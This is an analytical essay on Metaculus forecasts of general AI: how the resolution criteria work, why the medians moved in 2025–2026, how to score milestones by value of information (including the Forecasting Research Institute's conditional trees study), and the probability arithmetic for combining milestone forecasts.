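Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows that by late February 2026 the knowledge criterion required only a 90 percent average, so a low score in one subject could no longer disqualify a system by itself.

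AI systems are probably capable enough to meet the knowledge and programming criteria, because the tests are old and much easier than the mathematics and software tasks that companies now use to compare their best models. The risk is that nobody will publish the exact score required. Mistakes in an old benchmark's answer key can also lower the score of a model that answers every question correctly.

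GPT-4.5 has passed a five-minute Turing test, but the one required here lasts two hours, and its judges are supposed to be skilled at exposing machines. Current AI may already be able to pass, but short conversations can't establish that. It is therefore hard to tell whether this criterion is unmet because AI lacks the ability or because no one has run the test.

The model car is the only criterion where AI's ability is clearly in doubt. A robot has to handle many small parts, follow a long series of steps and recover from mistakes. AI that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot would not meet this criterion. The companies with the best language models may also have no particular reason to build a model Ferrari, although a similar enough assembly task would count.

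Another Metaculus forecast gives a rough idea of which criterion people expect to take longest. In October 2025, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) had a median of May 2029, while the general question had a median of 2033. If the same people answered both questions with similar tests in mind, they must have expected something other than conversation, most likely the robot criterion, to cause much of the delay. But only 175 people had answered the Turing-test question, about a tenth as many as the general one, and the two groups may have had different views.

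### From having an ability to settling the question

Either question can resolve without anyone running the four tests if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that their system meets the criteria. If people dispute whether a system meets the weakly general criteria, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. On the general question, the same kind of committee can also decide without waiting for a demonstration or a statement.

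A developer could therefore resolve either question with a credible announcement, but only one about these criteria. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI that he personally thought "we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. AGI Society notes that neither named a definition or a test. Nvidia also didn't develop the model. Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was still open in early December.

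Both questions resolve to the day when someone first publicly described the qualifying system and its capabilities, even if the judgment comes later. If the experts decide in 2028 that a model announced in September 2026 met every criterion, the question resolves to the date of that announcement. But the date can be delayed for years if nobody runs a required test, because there may be no public description of the ability until someone does.

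Some of this delay shows up in forecasts about the Atari game. In November 2025, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) had a median of 29 April 2026 for learning the game in under 30 minutes. The weakly general question allows 200 times as much play, yet its median was about a year and a half later. If the game had been the only thing left, the two dates should have been close together. The gap could reflect the other criteria, the wait until someone combines everything in one system, and disagreements between the two groups of forecasters. A specialised game-playing program may also have been enough for the 30-minute question.

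This is why the median needs adjusting before it can serve as an estimate of when AI first has the listed abilities. That date may be much earlier, particularly for the weakly general question, where most of the remaining obstacles have little to do with ability. The adjustment should be smaller for the general question if robots still can't do the assembly.

### How the forecasts moved

The Decoder reported in 2023 that the median for the weakly general question had been 2050 in early 2020, when about 20 people had answered, and October 2042 about a year before the article. By the time of the article, it had fallen to January 2026, with 747 forecasters. The table continues the series from 2025, with lower and upper quartiles in brackets where available. Two of the figures for the general question come from copies in Longterm Wiki and Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*.

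| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Dec 2026 (Sep 2025 – Oct 2029) | | Metaculus |
| February 2025 | | Apr 2030 (Oct 2026 – Apr 2038) | Metaculus |
| July 2025 | May 2027 (Dec 2025 – May 2030) | | Metaculus |
| Early September 2025 | Apr 2027 (Jan 2026 – May 2030) | | Metaculus |
| Mid-October 2025 | Aug 2027 (Mar 2026 – Mar 2031) | Oct 2033 | Barnett |
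| Late October 2025 | Oct 2027 | Jun 2033 (Oct 2028 – Jun 2045) | Anthony |
| February 2026 | | Apr 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
| March 2026 | | Sep 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 2026 | Jun 2028 (Nov 2026 – Mar 2032) | Feb 2033 (Mar 2029 – Jun 2041) | Metaculus |
| Between July and October 2026 | Sep 2027 (Sep 2026 – Nov 2029) | Nov 2030 (Mar 2028 – Oct 2036) | Metaculus |
| Early December 2026 | | Apr 2030 | Metaculus |

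Both medians shifted to later dates during 2025 and back toward earlier ones in the second half of 2026. The general question's median moved more than three years later before returning to its February 2025 value, so comparing only the first and last forecasts would miss the change.

Mollick was puzzled that forecasters expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, even though, by his count, AI had since passed two of the four tests (Blockchain.News, *Weak AGI Criteria Debate*, March 2026). His comparison depends on which earlier month is used, since the median was still in the 2040s in early 2022, but the later dates of 2025 and early 2026 need explaining.

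### Why the dates moved

Part of the explanation is that a median moves later as time passes, even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Let F be a forecaster's cumulative curve, and suppose the event hasn't happened by date s. The forecaster has to remove the probability before s and scale up the rest. The new median is the date t at which the old curve reaches

F(t) = (1 + F(s)) / 2.

In January 2025, the forecast for the weakly general question had a lower quartile of 10 September 2025. If the event hadn't happened by that day, F(s) was 0.25, and the new median should have been the date at which the January curve reached 62.5 percent. That date lies between the old median of December 2026 and the old upper quartile of October 2029. A straight line between those two points gives May 2028. A skewed curve, which rises faster at first, gives about December 2027.

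The actual median in early September 2025 was April 2027, only four months later than in January, although the passage of time alone should have moved it by a year or more. The same calculation from September 2025 to June 2026 gives a median between late 2028 and spring 2029, but the actual median was earlier, in June 2028. So the later dates on this question are not evidence that forecasters had become more pessimistic about AI.

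Forecasters may even have become more optimistic. But stale forecasts could produce the same pattern, because people who never return to update their forecasts leave probability on dates that have passed. Forecasters also have a legitimate reason to leave some probability on those dates, since a later ruling could assign one of them.

For the general question, though, the passage of time explains only part of the shift in the median, from April 2030 in February 2025 to October 2033 in mid-October 2025. The February forecast put a quarter of its probability before October 2026. If that quarter was spread evenly, about a tenth of the total probability was on dates that had passed by mid-October. Ruling out those dates would move the median to late 2031 at most. The remaining two years must have come from changed opinions or a change in who was forecasting, and a few dozen new forecasts could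 account for much of it.

The weakly general question did not move later than the passage of time implied, so disappointment with AI progress in 2025 probably doesn't explain the general question's later date. Forecasters may have grown more doubtful about something specific to the general question, such as the robot or the longer Turing test, or about whether anyone would run the tests. The curve may also be almost flat around 2030, so a small loss of confidence could move the median by years.

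There is little sign that loosening the rule on exam scores made a difference. The general question's median was June 2033 in late October 2025 and April 2033 in late February 2026, by which time Metaculus had dropped the 75 percent minimum. The comparison is a weak test because Metaculus may have made the change before October. But the small shift fits the view that forecasters never expected the exam questions to hold AI back.

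The shift in the second half of 2026 is easier to interpret. Between June and October at the latest, the weakly general median moved about nine months earlier and the general one more than two years earlier. The most likely cause is that forecasters changed their views of AI in general. Passing time can't explain the shift, because it only pushes dates later. A ruling on one criterion probably can't explain it either, because the hardest criteria differ between the questions, and a ruling on the Atari game wouldn't have affected the model car criterion. GPT-6 Astra's release in September may have contributed, but much of the shift could have come before it.

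### The title or the criteria

This all assumes that forecasters answer the question as written. Some critics suspect that many people see "general AI" in the title and enter the date when they expect AGI by their own definition, without considering criteria such as the one about the model Ferrari. If so, the forecast is closer to an opinion poll about an undefined term, and there is no point in working out which criterion causes the delay.

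The discussion on Metaculus gives the critics some support. Users can post "key factors" that they think will bring the date forward or push it back. In early December 2026, Metaculus listed a dozen for the general question, including regulation, contracts for computing power, a war over Taiwan and a collapse in funding. None was about robots, Turing tests, exam scores or programming problems. However, only a small minority of the 1,900 forecasters post and vote on key factors, and a war could delay a robot as well as AGI.

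The usual argument that Metaculus forecasters pay attention to the criteria that decide the outcome is that anyone who ignores them should lose points to people who don't. This is a good argument for a question that resolves next year, but it is much weaker for questions open until 2200, where a careless forecast carries almost no penalty. Still, at least some people do read the details, as the Manifold bet against a "unified" system shows.

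The dispute can't be settled from the medians, because people who forecast the criteria and people who answer the title could give the same date for different reasons. One person might choose 2027 for the weakly general question because they expect AI to become "weakly general" then, and another because they expect someone to finally run the Atari test that year. It would be more informative to see how forecasts respond to news that affects only the criteria or only the title. If a robot assembled the model car tomorrow, people who read the criteria should move their forecasts for the general question sharply earlier, while people who answer the title might hardly react. If a chief executive announced that AGI had arrived but didn't mention the tests, the people who answer the title should react more.

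Read literally, the April 2030 median is for a system that can hold a two-hour conversation, build a model car and pass two old benchmarks. Most of these tasks are short, so a system might do them all and still be unable to manage a project that takes weeks. The date would then be too early for AI that can replace most workers. But AI could also transform office work long before anyone shows it building a model car, and the date would be too late for predicting that change. Other Metaculus questions have the same ambiguity, including one about the number of months from "weak AGI" to superintelligence.

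Separate questions on each of the four criteria, and another on whether anyone will test them all on a single system, would show which requirement forecasters expect to take longest. If the model car accounted for most of the delay, a forecaster interested in office work could ignore that criterion and use the forecasts for the others.

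## Choosing milestones that are informative about the overall date

A milestone is useful for estimating an overall timeline only if learning whether AI had reached it would change the forecast. The law of total probability gives a way to check this. Let A be the arrival of general AI by 2035, and let M be some milestone that AI may reach by the end of 2027. Then

P(A) = P(M) × P(A | M) + P(not M) × P(A | not M),

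where P(A | M) is the probability of A if M happens.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 40 percent chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027. They give general AI by 2035 a 65 percent chance if AI reaches the milestone in time and a 40 percent chance if it doesn't. Their overall probability of general AI by 2035 should then be 0.4 × 0.65 + 0.6 × 0.40, or 50 percent. At the end of 2027 they will either raise this to 65 percent or lower it to 40, which is called Bayesian updating.

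The same numbers also show how likely the milestone is, depending on when general AI arrives. If general AI arrives by 2035, the chance that AI reached the milestone by 2027 is 0.26 / 0.50, or 52 percent. If it doesn't arrive by then, the chance is 28 percent. The milestone is therefore 1.86 times as likely if general AI arrives by 2035, so seeing it reached by 2027 multiplies the odds of general AI by 2035 by 1.86, from 50:50 to 65:35. Some people may find these probabilities easier to judge, because they can start from a world with general AI in 2035 and ask what 2027 probably looked like.

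A 40 percent chance of rising by 15 points exactly balances a 60 percent chance of falling by 10. A consistent forecaster's expected rises and falls always balance in this way. Anyone who expects next year's results to bring their timeline forward on average should bring it forward now. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) found the same balance in prices on the prediction market Polymarket. It grouped 2,088 price changes around news events by starting price, and in every group the average price afterwards was within one percentage point of the average before.

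### How much a milestone can tell

One measure of uncertainty about a yes/no event is its variance, p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent. In the example, the variance starts at 0.25. It falls to 0.2275 if AI reaches the milestone and to 0.24 if it doesn't, so the expected variance after learning the answer is 0.4 × 0.2275 + 0.6 × 0.24, or 0.235. That is a reduction of 0.015, or 6 percent. The 0.015 is also the expected improvement in the forecaster's Brier score. Even a milestone that would move the forecast by 10 or 15 points therefore leaves 94 percent of the uncertainty, on average.

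The table compares this milestone with three other invented ones. In each case, the forecaster starts by assigning a 50 percent chance to general AI by 2035.

| Milestone | P(M) | P(A \| M) | P(A \| not M) | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 40% | 65% | 40% | 6% |
| Almost certain to happen | 95% | 51% | 31% | 0.8% |
| Unlikely but dramatic | 2% | 95% | 49% | 1.7% |
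| Uncertain and closely linked | 50% | 75% | 25% | 25% |

A dramatic milestone would nearly settle the overall date if it happened, but it probably won't happen, and its absence would barely change the estimate. Forecasters who consider only the size of the possible update will choose too many milestones like this. A nearly certain milestone has the opposite problem, because the estimate would change much only if the milestone didn't happen. The question about the top ARC-AGI-2 score in 2026 had this problem by October.

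### The conditional trees study

The most thorough attempt to find informative questions about AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2024 conditional trees study. The study concerned the risk that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, rather than AI timelines. The institute wanted to know whether interviews with experts would produce more informative questions than those already popular on forecasting platforms.

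Its researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. They found the experts through their funders and their own contacts, and did not try to recruit a representative sample. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the risk of extinction above 10 percent, while the median expert in the XPT had put it at 3 percent.

Each interview took about an hour. The interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then listed events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would greatly raise the probability of extinction. They chose the best event and estimated the risk of extinction if it happened. They then did the same for later dates, usually following a single path of increasingly strong warning signs. The result was a conditional tree, a diagram in which each branch shows how an event changes the probability of what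 comes after it. The institute offered $1,000 to interviewees whose suggestions led to the most valuable questions.

A team of question writers turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters, who all put the risk of extinction below 1 percent, spent about a minute rating each one. The institute used these ratings, and those of five colleagues who stood in for worried experts, to choose a shorter list. It also included two random questions from the bottom half as a check. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts each rated three or six questions chosen at random.

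For each question c, people estimated P(c) and P(U | c), where U is extinction. Together with their overall P(U), these determine P(U | not c) by the law of total probability. The institute defined the value of information, or VOI, as

VOI = P(c) × KL(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × KL(P(U | not c), P(U)),

where KL(a, b) = a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another. VOI is the expected improvement in the forecaster's logarithmic score from learning the answer to c. The institute divided it by the improvement from learning whether U will happen. In the earlier example, this ratio is 4.4 percent, compared with 6 percent when based on variance.

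Nine of the 13 interview questions that the superforecasters rated in full scored higher than all ten popular platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platform questions (p = 0.025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant. The table gives some of the scores as a percentage of the maximum.

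| Question | Origin | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response is ineffective | Interviews | 6.34% | not asked |
| AI shuts many people out of banking, voting, travel or other basic services by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
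| No AI by 2070 is both generally capable and aligned with human intentions | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes a demanding Turing test before 2030 | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| AI matches human intelligence before 2040 | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| AI independently buys over $1 million of goods or services a year by 2030 | Interviews | 0.02% | 0.98% |

### How far to trust the scores

The comparison favoured the interview questions. Most of them had already done well in the quick ratings. The same eight superforecasters gave many of those ratings and all of the later ratings used in the comparison. The institute chose the platform questions mainly for their popularity. A fairer test would also have picked the most informative of the hundreds of AI questions on the platforms.

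One superforecaster's answer had a large effect on the results. This person gave AI only a 0.5 percent chance of shutting many people out of basic services by 2030, but said that if this happened, the risk of extinction would rise from 0.1 percent to 10 percent. The answer scored 25 percent of the maximum, while the other seven people averaged about 0.5 percent on the same question. Without that answer, the interview questions due by 2030 would have been roughly six times as informative as the platform ones, instead of nine times.

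The result also depends on the formula. Measured by variance, the same person's answers remove only about 5 percent of the uncertainty. KL divergence gives a higher figure because it puts much more weight on changes in very small probabilities. The two formulas differ much less when the starting probability is near 50 percent, as it often is for a timeline.

The institute acknowledges that its sample was small. After it corrected for multiple comparisons, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. Researchers also know little about how accurate conditional forecasts are. Many forecasters at first gave inconsistent answers, assigning a higher probability to extinction and the earlier event together than to extinction alone. The first questions resolve in 2030, when the institute could ask participants whether they had changed their minds as much as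 they expected. The institute has put its main question and four of the indicators on Metaculus, along with conditional pairs that link them, so that more people can forecast them.

### What carries over to timelines

The interview method and the formula can be used for any end point, but the scores are specific to extinction. An AI disaster might make extinction seem far more likely but hardly change a forecast of when AI will do most human work. The nine-fold advantage may not hold for AI timelines either. Questions about AI capabilities and investment, which are the most likely to help predict a date, made up 48 percent of the platform set and 36 percent of the interview set. Someone would have to repeat the study with an AI timeline as the end point to find out.

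The five colleagues who stood in for experts were poor at guessing what experts would find informative. A question about AI making purchases, which the institute drew at random from the bottom half, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. Anyone building a timeline for others should therefore ask them which milestones would change their minds. The experts also found questions due by 2030 much less informative than later ones, with averages of 0.63 and 5.9 percent of the maximum. Milestones in the next year or two may likewise reveal a lot about whether general AI arrives by 2030 but very little about whether it arrives by 2060.

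A forecaster can divide the timeline into periods, such as before 2030, 2030 to 2035, 2035 to 2045, and later or never. Dai and colleagues show that the VOI formula also works with more than two outcomes. For each milestone, the forecaster estimates the probability of each period twice, once assuming AI reaches the milestone and once assuming it doesn't.

Two milestones can also provide the same information. To allow for this, the institute asked seven of the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of four warning signs. By their averaged forecasts, extinction would be 10.7 times as likely as before if all four happened, and 0.3 times as likely if none did. Forecasters can't calculate these figures from ratings of single questions, because multiplying the separate increases would count any shared information more than once. After choosing one milestone, a forecaster should therefore judge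 the next by how much it would add once the answer to the first is known.

*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post by a Metaculus employee, adds the rule that the milestone can't share criteria with the end point. An AI that passes a two-hour Turing test has met one of the four criteria for Metaculus' general-AI question, so passing is bound to make that question more likely to resolve soon, whether or not the test is informative about AI's ability to do most jobs.

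The post also gives an example of someone who puts an event at 10 percent, but whose conditional forecasts imply 13 percent. It treats the difference as a sign that the milestone was informative, since thinking about it changed the person's mind. But the difference can appear even when the milestone is irrelevant. If the person gives 13 percent whether or not the milestone happens, it still scores 1.4 percent of the maximum under the post's formula, more than most of the questions in the institute's study scored with the superforecasters. It is safer to settle on one overall probability before calculating VOI.

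A conditional forecast also combines what a milestone is evidence of with what it causes. Will Aldred, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, was surprised that experts thought extinction more likely after AI had shut people out of basic services, because such a shock might make governments take the danger seriously. Avital Morris, one of the study's authors, replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that worried participants in a related study had expected deadlier warnings to reduce the risk. Similarly, an alarming demonstration could be evidence that general AI is close and also lead governments to delay it. Only the net effect matters for updating a timeline forecast, but the forecaster has to include both effects.

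### Watching forecasts change

Researchers can observe how much people actually update instead of asking them how much they would. Dai and colleagues gave eight AI models 293 Polymarket questions on topics other than sport, cryptocurrency and the weather. For each Polymarket question, a model read up to ten news articles and wrote a new yes/no question that should be settled within a particular 30-day period and whose answer should affect the market's forecast. The team then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before the answer became known with the average in the 24 hours after.

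The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found events worth an average of 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 bits for moments chosen at random and 0.129 bits for the largest price movement in each period. The milestone in the first example is worth 0.044 bits. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing. GPT-3.5 was not one of them, although participants in a small session at a 2023 forecasting conference had rated questions from a fine-tuned version of it as more informative than their own. People may therefore be poor judges of which questions are informative.

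Small differences in wording had large effects. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in 2025, one model wrote a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, and another wrote one about whether they would arrest and charge a suspect. The arrests provided 0.135 bits of information to a market on whether any jewels would be returned by the end of the year. The charges came four days later and provided 0.002 bits. The gap is partly due to the method, which counts only the final price change, and a forecaster asked a month earlier might have found the two questions about equally informative. But wording can also change the answer. When two models wrote very similar questions, the answers differed 24 percent of the time.

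This approach is harder to use for AI timelines. Prices move for many reasons, and daily trading on Polymarket tracks changes in opinion much better than daily movements on Metaculus' general-AI question, where many people rarely update their forecasts. A newly released model may also reach several milestones in the same week.

### Metaculus Indexes

Conditional forecasts take a lot of work, and Metaculus has tried a simpler approach. *Announcing Indexes* (Hickman, 2025) introduced a format for subjects too vague for a single question, such as whether the world will be ready for AGI. An index's author chooses a set of questions, weights each one, and decides whether a "yes" raises or lowers the index. Metaculus combines the forecasts into a weighted average between −100 and 100.

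For yes/no questions, a simple version of this calculation is

index = 100 × Σ w(2p − 1) / Σ w,

where w is a question's weight and p is the probability of the favourable answer. Suppose a safety law has a weight of 3 and an 80 percent chance, and a treaty has a weight of 1 and a 10 percent chance. The law scores 60, the treaty scores −80, and the index is 25.

Metaculus developed its AGI readiness index at a November 2024 workshop at The Curve, an AI conference. According to Metaculus' page for *The Curve*, it began with a set of questions on subjects such as governance, energy demand and social resilience. Participants imagined that AGI would arrive in 2030 and that they could ask an oracle three questions about the world just before it did. They debated the suggestions, looking for questions that had uncertain answers and didn't overlap too much. Each person then distributed ten points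 among the suggestions. Of the eight resulting questions, two tied for the highest weight, one on a law requiring outside audits, transparency and compliance with companies' own safety policies, and the other on a public list of AI incidents.

The oracle exercise is a good informal version of value of information (VOI), because nobody would waste one of three questions on something they already knew. But participants didn't have to estimate conditional probabilities, and Hickman says an author's weights can be entirely "vibes-based". Metaculus invites readers of its *AGI Readiness Index* to dispute the weights and suggest missing factors.

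A rising index means that forecasters expect more favourable answers to the chosen questions, but it does not give a date for AGI. The readiness index assumes the date from the start, and an index on AI progress would not produce one either, because nothing in the calculation links a value of 25 to any particular year. Averaging can also give the same index for cases that could imply very different timelines. The index is zero when two questions are both at 50 percent, and also when one is certain to succeed and the other is certain to fail. If two questions measure nearly the same thing, the index counts it twice.

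By July 2026, Metaculus also had an AI Diffusion Index, with 21 questions on how quickly society will adopt AI through 2030. It is more closely related to timelines, but adoption can lag years behind what AI can do. To get a date from either index, someone would have to ask forecasters when they would expect general AI given different values of the index, or replace the index's weights with a model of AI progress.

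### The questions that are easy to ask

All these methods can only choose among questions that someone has written. Benchmark questions are easy to write because benchmarks have a clear score and a public source. It is much harder to write questions about whether AI is reliable enough to work unsupervised, whether it can learn from months of experience in a job, or how much work companies have handed over to it. These factors may separate a high test score from the ability to replace most workers.

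Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, ran into this problem when it compiled *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023). It admits that its line between questions suitable for a tournament and those too hard to resolve is fairly arbitrary, and that Metaculus, which requires explicit criteria, would exclude more questions than Manifold, which has looser rules. Arb worded many of the questions so that a panel would resolve them by subjective judgment. Metaculus later developed a subset of them for its site.

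The conditional trees study measured the gap more directly. One researcher compared 31 of the experts' suggestions about AI alignment with the questions on forecasting platforms. Existing questions completely or mostly covered only two of the suggestions, and partly covered another 12. The suggestions weren't about timelines, and the ratings were one person's judgment, but the experts clearly cared about things that few people had asked forecasters to predict.

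Turning an expert's suggestion into a precise question can also change what it measures. One expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's study suggested AI systems that help to develop AI, and gave automated review articles as an example of the ability involved. The finished question requires two of three things: AI-written review articles in good journals, commercial apps written entirely by AI, and a survey in which most leading mechanical engineering researchers say they couldn't do their work without AI. All three could happen without AI contributing much to AI research. Another expert proposed AI that learns well from long-delayed feedback. The resulting question can be satisfied in two ways, one of which only requires the leading language model to have trained on tasks with at least 100 steps. That is weak evidence of how well it learned.

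Forecasts of vaguely defined milestones are hard to use. In May 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* listed a 17 percent chance of a "major breakthrough" in continual learning by the end of the year. Continual learning, in which a model keeps acquiring skills after its release, could matter a great deal for timelines. But the listing doesn't define a major breakthrough, so readers can't safely update on the forecast.

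It is easier to write forecasting questions about AI adoption when someone regularly publishes a figure for it. Good Judgment Open's *What will be the overall artificial intelligence (AI) model adoption rate* uses an index from the business-payments company Ramp, which put adoption by US businesses at 40.1 percent in April 2025. But a company that uses AI occasionally may count the same as one that has automated half its work. More detailed questions may attract very few forecasters. Metaculus' *What percentage of business leaders will describe their deployment of AI* (2025), on how many will call it "mature" in 2029, had three in October 2025, while the ARC-AGI-2 question had 755 a year later.

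Some of the most informative facts aren't public. Sarma and colleagues consider AI's contribution to AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in ability, and suggest that planners rethink long timelines if AI automates more than half of that research. AI companies are best placed to measure this, but they may not want competitors or regulators to see the results. To resolve a forecasting question about it, forecasters would need the companies to publish a comparable figure, or would have to rely on indirect evidence.

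Automated question writing could make the bias worse. Bosse and colleagues had an AI check whether each question was difficult, uncertain and open to reasonable disagreement. A question can meet all three of these sensible requirements and still have no bearing on any larger issue. A program generating thousands of such questions would mostly add questions on subjects that already have good public data.

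A timeline that relies only on benchmarks will probably be too early, because benchmarks can leave out requirements such as reliability. An AI that completes each task 80 percent of the time will complete ten in a row only about 11 percent of the time, if the failures are independent. A forecaster can reduce the bias by listing what general AI would require before looking for questions, and by noting which requirements have no matching question. A rough personal estimate for those requirements is better than leaving them out. Arb also suggests paying organisations such as Our World in Data to collect the missing figures.

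### Yearly tests of generality

Another remedy is to create a better test. Metaculus has proposed an annual event that would test the most general AI systems available on a new set of tasks. Developers wouldn't know the tasks in advance, so they couldn't train systems specifically for them. Each system would receive a score for generality instead of a pass or fail, and the test would have to distinguish even between systems that are only weakly general. Forecasters would predict the results in questions that last one year.

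With new tasks each year, forecasters would get annual feedback while people still cared about the scores, and companies could not make the question trivial by practising on the test. But new tasks would make it harder to compare one year with the next. A rise from 50 to 60 percent could mean that AI had improved or that the tasks were easier. The organisers could distinguish between these explanations by running some of the previous year's systems on the new tasks, or by having people attempt both sets.

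One commenter worried that a highly publicised score would encourage companies to compete for it and speed up AI development, and said that at least three people connected with the research organisation Rethink Priorities shared this concern. The proposal's writer agreed that the objection was serious and said that Metaculus should consider the consequences, probably with the help of forecasts, before going ahead.

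Forecasters can already predict some broader scores. In late 2026, Metaculus's estimate of the highest score any model would have on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on December 31 was 66.8. That index combines several benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Dai and colleagues used to compare models, combines results from more than 50. A combined score is harder to raise by training for a single test, and questions about it can resolve every year. But it won't measure months of learning on the job if none of its benchmarks does.

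## The arithmetic of combining milestone forecasts

A forecaster who has chosen a few informative milestones has a probability curve for each one, but not yet for general AI. How to combine these curves depends on how the milestones relate to general AI. It might require all of them, any one might be enough, or each might have to follow the one before. Under these assumptions, the same forecasts can give dates for general AI that are many years apart.

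### When general AI needs every milestone

If general AI requires every milestone on a list, it can't arrive before the last of them. For milestone dates T₁ to Tₙ, the simplest assumption is that the overall date is the latest one:

T = max(T₁, …, Tₙ).

The probability that T has passed by a given date is then the joint probability that all n milestones have happened by that date. Separate forecasts of the milestones put bounds on this probability but don't determine it.

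Take three milestones, each with a 70 percent chance of happening by 2030 and so a 30 percent chance of being late. If no two of them can be late together, the chances of delay add up to 90 percent, which leaves a 10 percent chance that all three are on time. If they are always late together, the chance is 70 percent. For milestones with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the joint probability lies between

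max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and min(p₁, …, pₙ).

Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.7³, or 34 percent. This is correct if the milestones are independent, meaning that news about some of them wouldn't change the forecast for the rest. AI milestones are unlikely to be independent, because cheaper computing power or faster research would bring most of them forward at once.

A simple way to include such a common driver is to imagine two equally likely worlds. In the fast world, each milestone has a 95 percent chance of happening by 2030, and in the slow one, 45 percent. The average is still 70 percent, so the separate forecasts haven't changed. But the chance that all three happen is now

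0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.45³ = 0.47.

The calculation still treats the milestones as independent within each world, and a forecaster who doubts this can add more worlds. Repeating the calculation for other years gives the full cumulative curve.

The common driver matters more when the list of milestones is longer. With ten milestones at 70 percent each, multiplying the probabilities gives a joint probability of 2.8 percent, while the two-world calculation gives 30 percent.

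The 95 and 45 percent are guesses, but a conditional forecast can help to set them. In this example, learning that one milestone happened by 2030 makes the fast world more likely and raises the probability of each of the others from 70 to 79 percent. A forecaster who would raise it to 90 percent thinks the milestones share a stronger common cause, and should set the two percentages further apart. A forecaster who would lower it below 70 percent, perhaps because the milestones compete for the same researchers, should expect a joint probability below 34 percent.

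### The latest median is too early

Using the latest milestone median as the overall median can make the estimated timeline too short. Suppose three independent milestones each have a median of four years from now. The chance that all three have happened by then is 0.5³, or 12.5 percent. For the chance of all three to reach 50 percent, each milestone needs a 79 percent chance, because 0.79³ is about 0.5.

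How much later that is depends on the spread of the curves. A common choice for waiting times is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. With a standard deviation of 1 on the natural log scale, each of these milestones has a one-in-six chance of taking more than about 11 years. The median date for the last milestone to arrive is then about nine years away, more than twice as far off as the latest of the individual medians.

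The latest milestone median is a lower limit on the median for general AI, because general AI can't be more likely to arrive by a given date than any one of its requirements. The two medians are equal if the milestones always arrive early or late together, and close if one milestone is far behind the others. With milestone medians of one, one and ten years and the same spread as before, the overall median is about 10.3 years. A forecaster who is confident about which milestone will come last can therefore almost ignore the rest.

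Small chances of "never" also build up. If each of ten independent milestones has a 10 percent chance of never happening, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one never does. The overall curve then never rises above 35 percent, so it has no median. That may be reasonable for a demanding definition of general AI, but it is more often a sign that the list includes milestones that general AI doesn't need.

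### When one route is enough

Several research approaches might each lead to general AI by themselves. The overall date is then the earliest one, T = min(T₁, …, Tₙ), and if the routes are independent,

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ),

where each p is the probability that the route has succeeded by date t. Three routes with a 70 percent chance each give 1 − 0.3³, or 97 percent. A common driver now lowers the answer, because in the slow world all the routes tend to fail together. The table compares the two cases and adds one in which general AI needs any two of the three milestones.

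| General AI needs | Possible range | Independent | Common driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 10–70% | 34% | 47% |
| At least two | 55–100% | 78% | 71% |
| At least one | 70–100% | 97% | 92% |

The earliest median is also a poor guide here, this time because it is too late. Three independent routes, any one of which would be enough, give an overall median of about 1.8 years if each has a median of four years and the same spread as before.

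This formula fails most often because the routes share an obstacle. Someone might list larger language models, models trained on video, and models trained in simulated worlds as three separate routes, although all three could stall if nobody solves learning on the job. Listing more routes can also make almost anything look likely, and it isn't hard to think of ten. If ten independent routes each have a 10 percent chance of success, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds.

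Many lists mix the two structures. Suppose general AI needs reliability and also needs either learning on the job or a very large working memory, and each of these three has a 70 percent chance. If they are independent, the chance of meeting both requirements is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²), or 64 percent. The two-world calculation gives 63 percent. The common driver makes it more likely that both requirements are met but less likely that one route succeeds when the other fails, and here the two effects nearly cancel. Ignoring dependence therefore sometimes makes little difference, but a forecaster has to do the calculation to find out.

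### Milestones in sequence

Some milestones can only happen in order. If AI must automate AI research before it can do nearly all human work, the overall date is the date of the first milestone plus the gap between them:

T = T₁ + G.

Adding the median gaps between milestones, as people often do, usually gives too early a date. For example, if two independent gaps are each lognormal with a median of two years and a log standard deviation of 1, the medians add up to four years, but the median of the total is about 4.9 years. Each gap has a long right tail, so one very long gap can lengthen the total by far more than one very short gap can shorten it. Means can be added, so the total has a mean of 6.6 years, twice the 3.3-year mean of each gap. The total also has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding 13 years.

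The error grows with the number of stages. For five such gaps, the medians add up to ten years, but the median of the total is about 14 years.

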